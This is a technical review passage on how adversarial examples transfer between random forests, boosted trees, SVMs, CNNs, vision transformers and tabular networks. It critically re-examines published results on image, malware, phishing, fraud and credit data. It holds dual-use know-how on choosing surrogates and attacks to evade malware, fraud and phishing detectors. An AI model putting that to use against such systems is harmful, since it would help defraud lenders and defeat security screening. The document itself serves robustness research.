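These perturbations were dense, since they could change all 42 changeable features at once, but the trees resisted them, so dense changes are not enough to defeat a forest. Zaro suggests, without having verified it, that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't change. Locking 40 of the 82 features at random would not have this effect, because a path of eight tests would still include a changeable feature more than 99% of the time. The locked features would have to be the ones that best separate attacks from normal traffic.

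Another possible reason is the alarm threshold. Zaro set each detector to flag 1% of normal traffic, although the two classes were almost perfectly separable. At that setting, a forest may raise an alarm when only a small minority of its trees vote "attack", so an attacker would have to make nearly all of them vote "normal". In the tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, by contrast, the attacks could change every feature and were meant to cause errors in both directions.

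### Training trees to be robust

Robust training mostly changes how a tree chooses its splits. Suppose a pixel is 0 in every image of a 9 and at least 0.3 in every image of an 8. Thresholds of 0.002 and 0.15 both separate the training images perfectly, so ordinary training scores them equally. A robust method also accounts for how many images an attacker could push across each threshold. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, every 9 can cross 0.002, but no image can cross 0.15.

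Groot, one of the fastest methods of this kind, counts the points an attacker could move across each candidate threshold and picks the best split under that assumption. Other methods build the attacker into boosting. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight methods, including ordinary training, and checked the results exactly. These are median robust accuracies, in percent, with features scaled differently from one data set to the next:

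| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosted trees | Groot forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 83 | 80 | 92 | 90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 70 | 66 | 69 | 72 |
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 84 | 81 | 84 | 85 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 41 | 45 | 58 | 60 |
| IEEE-CIS card fraud | 0.00015 | 10 | 3 | 76 | 78 |

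On three of the data sets, robust training made little difference because ordinary forests already did well at the chosen budget. It made a large difference on the fraud data, where a shift of 0.00015 reduced an ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10% but the Groot forest's by only one point. Groot lowered clean accuracy by at most three points on any data set and trained in a few seconds at most, while Robust Boost took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes.

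Gerlach and colleagues set each budget so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classified correctly, but on the fraud data, the forest in the table misclassified 87% of such inputs when they were attacked. At such a tiny budget, robustness apparently depends heavily on a forest's settings or on the particular training run.

High robust accuracy can also be a sign of a poor classifier. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their models gained robustness by favouring the most common class.

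*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that minimises the loss under attack at every step of building a tree, and reported ensembles "nearly insensitive to evasion attacks" on three data sets. The method did less well in later tests by Gerlach and colleagues, where TREANT forests never beat Groot forests. On the wine data they reached 77%, less than an ordinary forest. They took 9 to 48 minutes to train on the three small data sets and consistently ran out of time on the large ones.

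A simpler approach is to attack the ensemble and add the resulting examples to its training data. Rajhans and Khawarev did this with Square Attack, adding a quarter as many examples as the training set held. For boosted trees on the phishing data, average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 37.2% to 75.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. But for the forest on the same data, average accuracy under the attack fell from 76.9% to 72.0%.

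Kantchelian and colleagues had found a more serious side effect. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, they attacked the current ensemble by changing up to 28 pixels in every training image, then added the altered images to the training data for the next tree. The final ensemble was more accurate than the original boosted trees and, measured by ℓ0, apparently more robust than even the RBF SVM. But it was less robust than the original trees under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

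The losses are more certain than the gain. The solver could not finish on the hardened ensemble, so the researchers reported the smallest change it had found after an hour. The true minimum may be smaller than this, but not larger. If it is smaller, the improvement under ℓ0 might shrink or disappear, and the ensemble would be even weaker under the other three norms.

### Do robust trees resist transferred examples?

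A tree ensemble's certified robustness also holds against transferred examples within the certified budget. Gerlach and colleagues call a model robust at an input if no perturbation of size ε or less changes its label. This covers every such perturbation, whether an attacker finds it on the ensemble, on a neural network or by luck. If an exact check gives a forest a robust accuracy of 76% on a test set, no transfer attack with the same norm and budget can reduce its accuracy on that set below 76%.

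However, the guarantee holds only up to the budget, and most of the budgets in the table are far smaller than those in transfer experiments. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05 covers an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels, because each pixel changes by only 0.036, but not a perturbation of the same length that changes a few pixels by 0.3.

Robust training may help or hurt outside the certified region. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a tree ensemble against sparse changes, and it became more sensitive to dense ones. Gradient attacks on a network or an SVM under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget usually produce dense changes, so such an ensemble could be more vulnerable to transferred examples than an ordinary one. On UNSW-NB15, training boosted trees on Square Attack examples also raised their average accuracy under HopSkipJump by 8.1 points, so some of the benefit carried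 over to a different attack. Neither these two studies nor Gerlach and colleagues tested their hardened trees on examples made on a surrogate. That experiment would be easy to run with a Groot forest and an ordinary forest as targets, using budgets both within and beyond the certified one.

An ensemble that fails an exact check may still resist transferred examples. The solver only has to find one misclassified point within the budget, and an attacker who can't see the ensemble may never find that point.

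### The same examples on 100 networks and 100 forests

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ran an experiment that bears on whether an adversarial example fools a target because the original input was easy to attack or because the target was weak. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate and made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test digits. They then sent all 100,000 examples to 100 random forests and to 100 more networks, which had the same architecture and training data as the surrogate and differed only in their random starting weights.

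Katzir and Elovici found that, on average, each example changed the label given by 8% of the networks and 74% of the forests. The networks were near-copies of the surrogate, while the forests were a completely different kind of model.

The attack helps to explain this because it produces minimum-distance examples, which often fall just short of another network's boundary. The position of that boundary hardly matters for a forest, since a small, dense change can cross many of its thresholds. Stronger examples would probably have fooled more of the networks, so the gap between 8% and 74% is specific to this attack.

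Within each group of targets, some original digits were easy to attack and others hard, almost regardless of which of the 100 perturbations the attacker used. For the networks, the transfer rates of examples made from the same digit had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. For the forests, the figures were 0.13 and 0.37.

But the digits that were easy to attack on networks were not reliably easy to attack on forests. The correlation between an example's transfer rate to the networks and its rate to the forests was only 0.24, so one rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The results suggest that vulnerability depends on where an input lies relative to the boundaries that a model family tends to produce. If it depended on the input alone, the two rates should rise and fall together, and the model alone can't explain why the choice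 of digit mattered within a group.

A correlation of 0.24 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two averages are so far apart. In an extreme case, 8% of the examples would fool every network and the rest would fool none, while 74%, including all of that 8%, would fool every forest and the rest would fool none. The strongest examples against networks would then all be among the strongest against forests, yet the correlation would be only 0.17. The real rates were not all 0% or 100%, so a higher correlation was possible, but the observed correlation must be low partly because most examples fooled hardly any networks. Comparing the order of the examples in the two groups, or using a larger budget so that both averages are closer to 50%, would be a fairer test.

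Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't tell from tests on one kind of model whether a particular example will fool another, so transfer is of little use to anyone who can't risk failure, such as a person trying to get past face recognition at an airport. That is reasonable for an attacker with a single attempt, but a spammer or a fraudster can try again, so a forest that changes its answer on 74% of such examples is still vulnerable. Their results suggest that after a failure it is better to start from a different input than to perturb the same one in another way, because examples made from the same digit tend to succeed or fail together.

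## Neural networks as surrogates and as targets

An attacker who doesn't know the target's model type will usually train a neural network as the surrogate, because a network has a usable gradient and can approximate almost any boundary. But this flexibility can also make the attack transfer less well. A network's loss has many small peaks that depend on its random starting weights and training data, and a many-step attack can climb one of them and end at a point that fools only that network. Researchers call this surrogate overfitting, by analogy with a classifier that learns the noise in its training data. It is the usual explanation, though not the only possible one, when single-step FGSM transfers better than a many-step attack.

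### Where the explanation came from

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested transfer between four ImageNet networks, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, they compared FGSM with two attacks of 20 small steps. One of these raised the loss, as FGSM does, and the other pushed the image towards the class to which the surrogate gave the lowest probability. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the twelve surrogate-target pairs of different networks.

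| Attack | Surrogate's error | Target's error on examples that fooled the surrogate | Target's error on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66 | 54 | 51 |
| Many steps, higher loss | 76 | 39 | 46 |
| Many steps, least likely class | 99 | 12 | 31 |

Attacks that worked better on the surrogate transferred less well. Kurakin and colleagues offered overfitting as one possible explanation but said they had not studied it further.

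The counting rule accounts for much of the difference between the first two attacks, which shrinks from 15 points to 5 when all examples are counted. FGSM fooled the surrogate on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, which would raise its rate in the middle column. The last column includes ordinary mistakes. One of the networks misclassified 22% of images without any attack, so transfer does not explain most of the 31% in the bottom row.

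Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) avoided both problems in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* by attacking 1,000 images that every network classified correctly. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. I-FGSM examples always fooled Inception v3 but fooled Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. When the examples were made on Inception v4 and tested on Inception v3, however, I-FGSM succeeded more often than FGSM, at 35.8% compared with 32.7%.

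Their remedy, MI-FGSM, follows a running sum of all the gradients so far instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

The momentum attack scales each gradient to the same ℓ1 norm and combines it with earlier gradients, so one unusual gradient can't redirect the attack. The parameter μ, set to 1, controls how much the earlier gradients count. For adversarial examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate to 48.8%.

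Attacks on several surrogates at once give the best evidence in these experiments for overfitting to a single surrogate. Dong and colleagues averaged the output scores of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the examples on a fourth. Depending on the target, FGSM now succeeded between 36% and 46% of the time, and I-FGSM, which takes many steps, between 44% and 72%. I-FGSM did better against all four targets. A quirk of one network has little effect on the average of three, so the extra steps mostly exploit what the networks have in common.

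### Poor direction or small change

A multi-step attack often leaves part of its perturbation budget unused, which also weakens transfer. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of ε/10, and the gradient for one pixel is positive in seven of them and negative in three. The pixel ends up only 0.4ε from where it started, while FGSM would move it by the full ε.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) varied step size and number of steps separately, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Increasing either improved transfer, and the success rate closely followed the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. The paper attributes I-FGSM's earlier poor transfer to too few steps rather than too many.

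That seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that I-FGSM transferred less well as the number of steps rose from one to ten. But they divided a fixed budget among the steps, so each step became smaller and the total change probably shrank. Zhang, Benz and colleagues kept the step size fixed. In the pixel example, 25 steps of ε/10 with the same mix of signs would bring the pixel to the limit.

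Perturbation size also can't fully explain transfer, because FGSM already produces nearly the largest ℓ2 norm that its ℓ∞ budget allows, and I-FGSM can still beat it. The best settings depend on the target too. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), going from 10 to 50 steps raised the success rate against undefended networks by 6.9% on average. Larger step sizes worked better against undefended networks, and smaller ones worked better against defended networks.

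### A network attacks a malware forest

Both explanations are relevant to the experiment in which Alevcan and colleagues attacked a random forest through a small network trained on the forest's labels. The data came from EMBER2018, a public collection of features from Windows programs. The researchers described each program by 30 numbers, such as its file size and its number of sections, and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1. They then tested eight budgets on 1,195 programs. These are the forest's error rates for five of the budgets:

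| ℓ∞ budget | FGSM | PGD | ℓ2 norm of PGD's changes as a share of FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.77 |

The forest misclassified 11.8% of the programs without an attack. The two attacks raised this rate by about 7 and 4 percentage points at the smallest budget, and by at least 41 and 33 points at their peaks, when the forest misclassified 52.9% and 45.2% of the programs.

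FGSM transferred better than PGD at every budget, and Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfitted the surrogate network. If so, PGD should have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did. But the published transfer scores imply that both attacks fooled it about 66% of the time at every budget. If the scores are right, PGD fitted the surrogate no better than FGSM did, and the results show no sign of overfitting. The scores may be wrong, however, because the paper's text says that the attacks fooled the surrogate more often as the budget rose.

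PGD's changes were also 21% smaller on average, which explains part of the gap. At a budget of 0.10, they were about as large as FGSM's would be at 0.078. Results at neighbouring budgets suggest that FGSM would have reached about 40% at 0.078, against 36% for PGD at 0.10, so the difference in size accounts for more than half of the original 9-point gap. It doesn't explain the gap at the largest budget, 0.20. PGD's changes there were slightly larger than FGSM's at 0.15, but PGD was still almost 8 points behind.

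The rest of the gap could arise because a forest's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, so it crosses every threshold within that distance in the chosen direction. PGD leaves some features short of the limit, so it can miss some of those thresholds. A control that moved every feature up or down at random by the full budget would show how many errors depend on distance alone, but Alevcan and colleagues don't report one.

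The reported difference between the attacks is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. But the test treats the eight budgets as separate trials, even though all eight used the same forest, network and programs. It is therefore weak evidence that a newly trained network would give the same result. The attack also changed only the feature values, and some of the resulting combinations may not correspond to any working program.

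### From VGG16 to classifiers that use edges

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked classifiers that take histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) as input instead of raw pixels. HOG, an older way of describing images, divides an image into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each of several directions within each cell. The "gradients" are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a model's loss.

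The researchers made FGSM and PGD examples on VGG16, a convolutional network, and converted them into HOG features. The targets were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM, all trained on features from clean CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 4/255, FGSM removed 17% to 59% of the original accuracy, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings.

These losses look larger than they are. Hsain and colleagues attacked the training images, and they appear to have tested each classifier on the same images it had learned from. They also give cross-validation results, which measure accuracy on images held out of training, for one of the HOG settings:

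| Classifier | Held-out images, no attack | Training images, no attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| RBF SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

Much of the apparent damage from the attacks may be the loss of memorised answers. The RBF SVM's apparent 43-point loss under FGSM leaves it at 31.0% accuracy, close to the 33.4% it achieves on new images without an attack. The nearest-neighbour classifier does better on attacked training images than on clean new ones. A training image is its own nearest neighbour until it is altered, and random noise might remove that match as effectively as an attack.

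The linear SVM gives cleaner evidence because it had memorised almost nothing, scoring 42.0% on its training images and 41.3% on held-out ones. FGSM reduced its accuracy by about a third, to 27.4%. So examples made on a network can still fool an SVM after being converted into edge features.

The perturbations may have been larger than stated, however. At ε = 8/255, Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and attacked images. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't lower the similarity that much for an image of ordinary brightness; it should stay above 0.99. Either they computed the similarity on something other than pixels, such as the HOG features, or the attack changed some pixels by more than 8/255.

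FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. This is weaker evidence than 32 separate tests would be, because 28 of the combinations used the same attacked images. But the surrogate's results fit the overfitting explanation better here than in the malware experiment. PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy to about 1% and FGSM only to about 18%, so the attack that transferred worse had fitted the surrogate better.

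Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits complex features of VGG16 that don't survive the conversion, while FGSM damages the edges directly. For example, if two neighbouring pixels differ by 2/255 and FGSM moves each by 4/255 in opposite directions, the difference can grow to 10/255, which creates a faint edge in a smooth area. When HOG scales each cell separately, that faint edge can count as much as a real one elsewhere. Scaling over blocks of 3 × 3 cells should reduce this effect, and with it the linear SVM kept 73% of its accuracy under FGSM instead of 65%.

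FGSM's advantage over PGD extends beyond edge features and classical models. The same examples reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another convolutional network, from 90% to about 77% with FGSM and 83% with PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had reported the same ranking of attacks for transfer between networks ten years earlier.

The experiment has no planned repetitions, but two of the settings share the same HOG features and differ only in the attack's budget, so their accuracy without an attack should be the same. A small network trained on those features scored 48.5% without an attack in one setting and 42.0% in the other. Differences of a few points between HOG settings therefore mean little. The comparison of FGSM with PGD is more reliable because both attacks were tested on the same trained model.

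### From convolutional networks to transformers

In an experiment by Charles and colleagues, neural networks withstood most adversarial examples made on linear SVMs. Examples made on other networks are a greater threat, and the size of that threat depends on the architectures involved. A convolutional network builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and can use information from all of them when processing each one.

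The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tests both kinds as targets, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows average error rates in percent.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 |

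The transformers look almost three times as resistant as the convolutional networks under FGSM, but the two groups are nearly equal under the strongest attack. MEF searches for a point where the surrogate's loss is high throughout the surrounding region, not just at a narrow peak. OPS averages gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and the surrogate. Both attacks take many steps, so taking many steps does not in itself prevent transfer, but it reduces transfer when the attack follows one network's gradient too closely.

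Transformers aren't simply harder to fool, as the results of Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, show. They made examples on small networks and tested them on larger ones, also at 16/255, using an attack that combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image. These are the accuracies of two targets:

| Surrogate | DenseNet201 (convolutional) | ViT-Base (transformer) |
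|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.5% | 53.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.1% | 43.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.0% | 60.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 34.3% | 33.9% |

The small transformer was the best surrogate for the large transformer and the worst for DenseNet201. The convolutional networks in a table like the previous one are therefore easier targets, because they resemble the surrogate.

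A network's name does not reliably show which other networks it resembles. Examples made on EfficientNet-B0 reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy to 5.4%, while those made on MobileNetV2 reduced it only to 21.3%. Awad and colleagues point out that MobileNetV3's designers adopted elements of EfficientNet.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on one-step adversarial examples, which raised its accuracy on such examples from 29.5% to 73.9% for perturbations of up to 16/255. Against a many-step attack that targeted the least likely class, its accuracy was still only 1.5%.

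After training on FGSM examples, the network classified 87.0% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. A network can therefore have a low error rate under FGSM because it has adapted to FGSM, without being robust.

Kurakin and colleagues thought the poor transfer of many-step adversarial examples would give indirect protection against attackers without access to the network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that this protection was weak, because perturbations made on an undefended network often fooled a network trained on one-step examples. The paper proposed training on examples made on several other networks as well.

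Networks trained in this way resisted examples made on a single surrogate fairly well. Dong and colleagues fooled three of them between 8% and 15% of the time with MI-FGSM examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. When they made the examples on six networks at once, the rates rose to between 23% and 40%. Two of the six had the same kind of defence as the target, which may have helped as much as the larger number of surrogates.

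### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

Two large studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether adversarially trained networks make better surrogates. Awad and colleagues conclude that these networks produce more transferable examples than ordinary ones. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that an attacker does best by matching the surrogate to the target, using a defended surrogate against a defended target and an ordinary surrogate against an ordinary target.

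Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures adversarially and also obtained an ordinary version of each. For the transfer tests, they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, using both versions of each, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet images. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks against 163 targets and took all the defended targets from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost. Fenaux and colleagues' figures are averages over the nine attacks, and their robust surrogate is the one with median robustness.

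| Surrogate and target | Awad: ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux: ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux: CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
| Robust to ordinary | 51.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary to robust | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Robust to robust | 51.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

In all the studies, a robust surrogate did two to four times as much damage to robust targets as an ordinary surrogate did. The results differ only for ordinary targets.

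Adversarial examples made on robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust and ordinary targets by about the same number of percentage points. Awad and colleagues stress that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another, citing an average accuracy of 13.2% when both surrogate and target were robust, the lowest of the four pairings. But robust targets were also less accurate before the attack, at 64% compared with 78% for ordinary ones.

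The disagreement most likely comes from the size of the budget relative to the surrogate's robustness. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks to resist changes of 2/255, and a direct attack at 5/255 left the four surrogates with 4% to 8% accuracy. At 16/255, the attack could go far beyond the point where these surrogates fail. Fenaux and colleagues used the budgets at which RobustBench tests its models, so their surrogates had been built to withstand changes of about that size. An example that hardly affects its own surrogate is unlikely to affect a different network.

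Other results fit this explanation. Jiang and Chen found that robust surrogates worked better on ImageNet at 16/255 and worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though the difference between the datasets might explain this. But Fenaux and colleagues found that they worked worse on ImageNet too, at 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think that tests with a budget as large as 16/255 overstate transfer, partly because a robust surrogate succeeds at that budget.

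LGV, one of the nine attacks, continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which probably undoes much of the adversarial training. With the most robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error of ordinary targets to 95.5%, nearly as high as the 98.4% it reached with an ordinary surrogate. The other eight attacks reached at most 33% with the same robust surrogate. So the surrogate's robustness, rather than its architecture or data, probably limited the other attacks.

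Even in the study by Awad and colleagues, the robust surrogate wasn't always better, though it did more damage in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target. Three of the five exceptions were the pairs from the same series: DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. A surrogate closely related to the target shares details with it that help the attacker, and adversarial training removes some of those details.

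It is less clear how robust the surrogate should be. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack the other defended networks. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that robustness matters little. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could reflect a real effect. A more direct test would be to craft adversarial examples on the same ordinary, slightly robust and very robust surrogates at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and find where the surrogates' ranking changes. Adding an SVM and a forest as targets would show whether the advantage extends beyond networks, which neither study tested.

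An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended must weigh both cases. On CIFAR-10, examples made on an ordinary surrogate with VNI-FGSM, another many-step attack with momentum, caused error rates of 85.6% on ordinary targets but only 15.7% on defended ones. Examples made on a surrogate of median robustness caused error rates between 29% and 30% on both. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the attacker's choice as a game in which the defender also decides whether to defend. The defender's best strategy is nearly always to defend, so the attacker can nearly always assume a defended target. Learning the defender's actual choice raised the expected error rate by at most about one percentage point.

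## Results on financial, medical and network data

In the image experiments, an attacker could change any pixel by any amount up to the budget. An attacker has much less freedom to change a loan application or a network traffic record, and this affects which attacks work and which models look robust. Tree ensembles are still hard to beat on such tabular data, so a difference between model families would matter more here than on digit images.

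### What an attacker can change in a table

Tables often contain different types of feature. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) uses the example of a bank loan. An applicant's account balance can take almost any value, but the number of existing credits must be a whole number, and age can only rise. A category such as type of employment is usually converted to a group of yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is 1. An FGSM step that raises all of them by 0.1 would produce values that no real applicant could have.

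Other rules link features to one another. In a phishing data set used in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), the host name can't be longer than the whole web address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. Attackers also can't change some features. The credit data in the same study have 47 features, but the lender sets 19 of them, so a dishonest applicant can change only 28.

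| Data | Rows | Features | Rules linking features | Positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (LCLD) | 1,220,092 | 47, of which 19 fixed | 10 | Loans not repaid, 20% |
| Phishing (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses, 50% |
| Intensive care (WIDS) | 91,713 | 186 | About 30 | Patients who died, 9% |

### A gradient stage, then an evolutionary search

Djilani and colleagues used the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which has become a standard test for neural networks on tabular data. Its first stage is a version of PGD that respects the rules. The attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the input breaks it. For the host name, the penalty could be max(0, host length − address length). It then climbs the loss minus the penalties:

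x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Repair(Proj(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η·sign(∇(L − Σ penalties))))

Proj keeps the input inside the budget, as in ordinary PGD, and Repair corrects the input where the step has broken a rule. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an early description of the method, the attack sets the gradient of every fixed feature to zero so that those features never change. The attack also uses momentum, adapts the step size η as it runs, and returns the best input it has found rather than the last.

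The second stage is an evolutionary search called MOEVA. It keeps a population of altered rows and, over many generations, favours those that stay close to the original, break few rules and make the model assign a low probability to the correct class. MOEVA needs only the model's output probabilities, so unlike the gradient stage, it also works on tree ensembles.

The attacks on networks and trees therefore differ, even though they share a name. This also affects how well the trees work as surrogates, because a search that rewards closeness to the original tends towards minimum-distance examples, which generally transfer less well.

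### The credit matrix

Djilani and colleagues attacked nine models, none of them an SVM. Five are neural networks designed for tables: RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME. Two more, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are transformers pretrained on synthetic tables. They take labelled rows as part of their input and classify new rows without further training. The other two are a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

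Robust accuracy in this study means recall on the positive class, the share of bad loans, phishing addresses or deaths that a model still detects under attack. False alarms don't lower it, so one adversarially trained TabNet scored 100% on a fourth data set by classifying every applicant as positive.

The table gives percent recall on the credit data with an attack budget of 0.5. The rows are the models the researchers used to make the adversarial examples, so the bold diagonal shows direct attacks.

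| Source | Forest | XGBoost | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTr. | VIME | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Forest | **27.5** | 42.1 | 40.3 | 63.8 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 39.2 | **10.3** | 30.3 | 63.8 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | **0.0** | 63.7 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
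| STG | 55.4 | 58.5 | 58.0 | **52.6** | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| TabNet | 28.1 | 24.2 | 12.3 | 65.1 | **0.3** | 52.1 | 47.2 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| TabTr. | 21.3 | 29.1 | 8.4 | 59.8 | 13.8 | **5.6** | 20.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | **2.8** | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 65.0 | 30.4 | 50.2 | 47.5 | **9.2** | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 32.9 | 65.0 | 41.5 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 26.0 | **10.1** |

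The random forest caught 27.5% of bad loans under direct attack, which would place it among the more robust models, but only 7.8% and 6.5% when the adversarial examples were transferred from RLN and VIME. The direct attack was therefore too weak to measure the forest's robustness, and relying on it alone would overestimate the forest's recall under attack about fourfold.

The likely reason is that the forest faced only the evolutionary search. Against RLN and VIME, the gradient stage alone cut recall to 0.2% and 3.6%, so nearly all the successful examples against them came from gradients. Djilani and colleagues ran the search for 100 generations and found that the number of generations mattered mainly for the two tree ensembles and the phishing data. Extra gradient steps do much less against the networks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) raised the number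 of steps from 10 to 100 for TabTransformer on the phishing data, and robust accuracy fell only from 8.9% to 8.3%.

Unlike the forest, STG held up against transferred examples. Its direct score of 52.6% could have come from a weak attack, but examples made on the eight other models scored no higher than 59.8%, which is reasonable evidence that STG resists changes of this kind. This also explains why STG was a poor surrogate, since most of the examples made on it didn't fool STG itself and there was little to transfer.

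The RLN row is the hardest to reconcile with any ranking of model families. Examples crafted on RLN left TabNet at 5.5% and STG at 63.7%, although all three are neural networks. The random forest and XGBoost were only 4 points apart, at 7.8% and 11.8%. Any comparison of how vulnerable neural networks and tree ensembles are on these data would depend almost entirely on which network was chosen to represent its family.

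### Phishing and intensive care

The next table gives recall for the other two data sets, with the most damaging surrogate for each target in brackets.

| Target | Phishing: no attack | Direct | Best transfer | Intensive care: no attack | Direct | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 10.6 | 17.1 (TabTr.) | 77.5 | 60.9 | 66.5 (TabTr.) |
| STG | 93.3 | 56.9 | 81.3 (VIME) | 77.6 | 63.6 | 70.1 (RLN) |
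| TabNet | 93.4 | 9.1 | 37.5 (RLN) | 79.7 | 5.5 | 47.4 (TabPFNv2) |
| TabTr. | 93.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 (RLN) | 75.5 | 46.0 | 65.8 (RLN) |
| VIME | 92.5 | 47.1 | 69.1 (STG) | 72.3 | 50.3 | 62.3 (TabTr.) |
| Forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 (RLN) | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 (TabNet) |
| XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 (TabTr.) | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 (TabICL) |
| TabPFNv2 | 97.0 | 25.4 | 62.5 (XGBoost) | 70.5 | 30.8 | 46.2 (TabICL) |
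| TabICL | 96.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 (RLN) | 75.5 | 30.5 | 56.4 (TabTr.) |

On the phishing data, by contrast, the forest did worse under direct attack than under transfer. It kept 48.3% under direct attack and between 76% and 88% under transfer, depending on the surrogate. Testing with transferred examples alone would have made the forest look much safer than it is. Either kind of test can miss a weakness, so the lower result is the better estimate, though a stronger attack could reduce it further.

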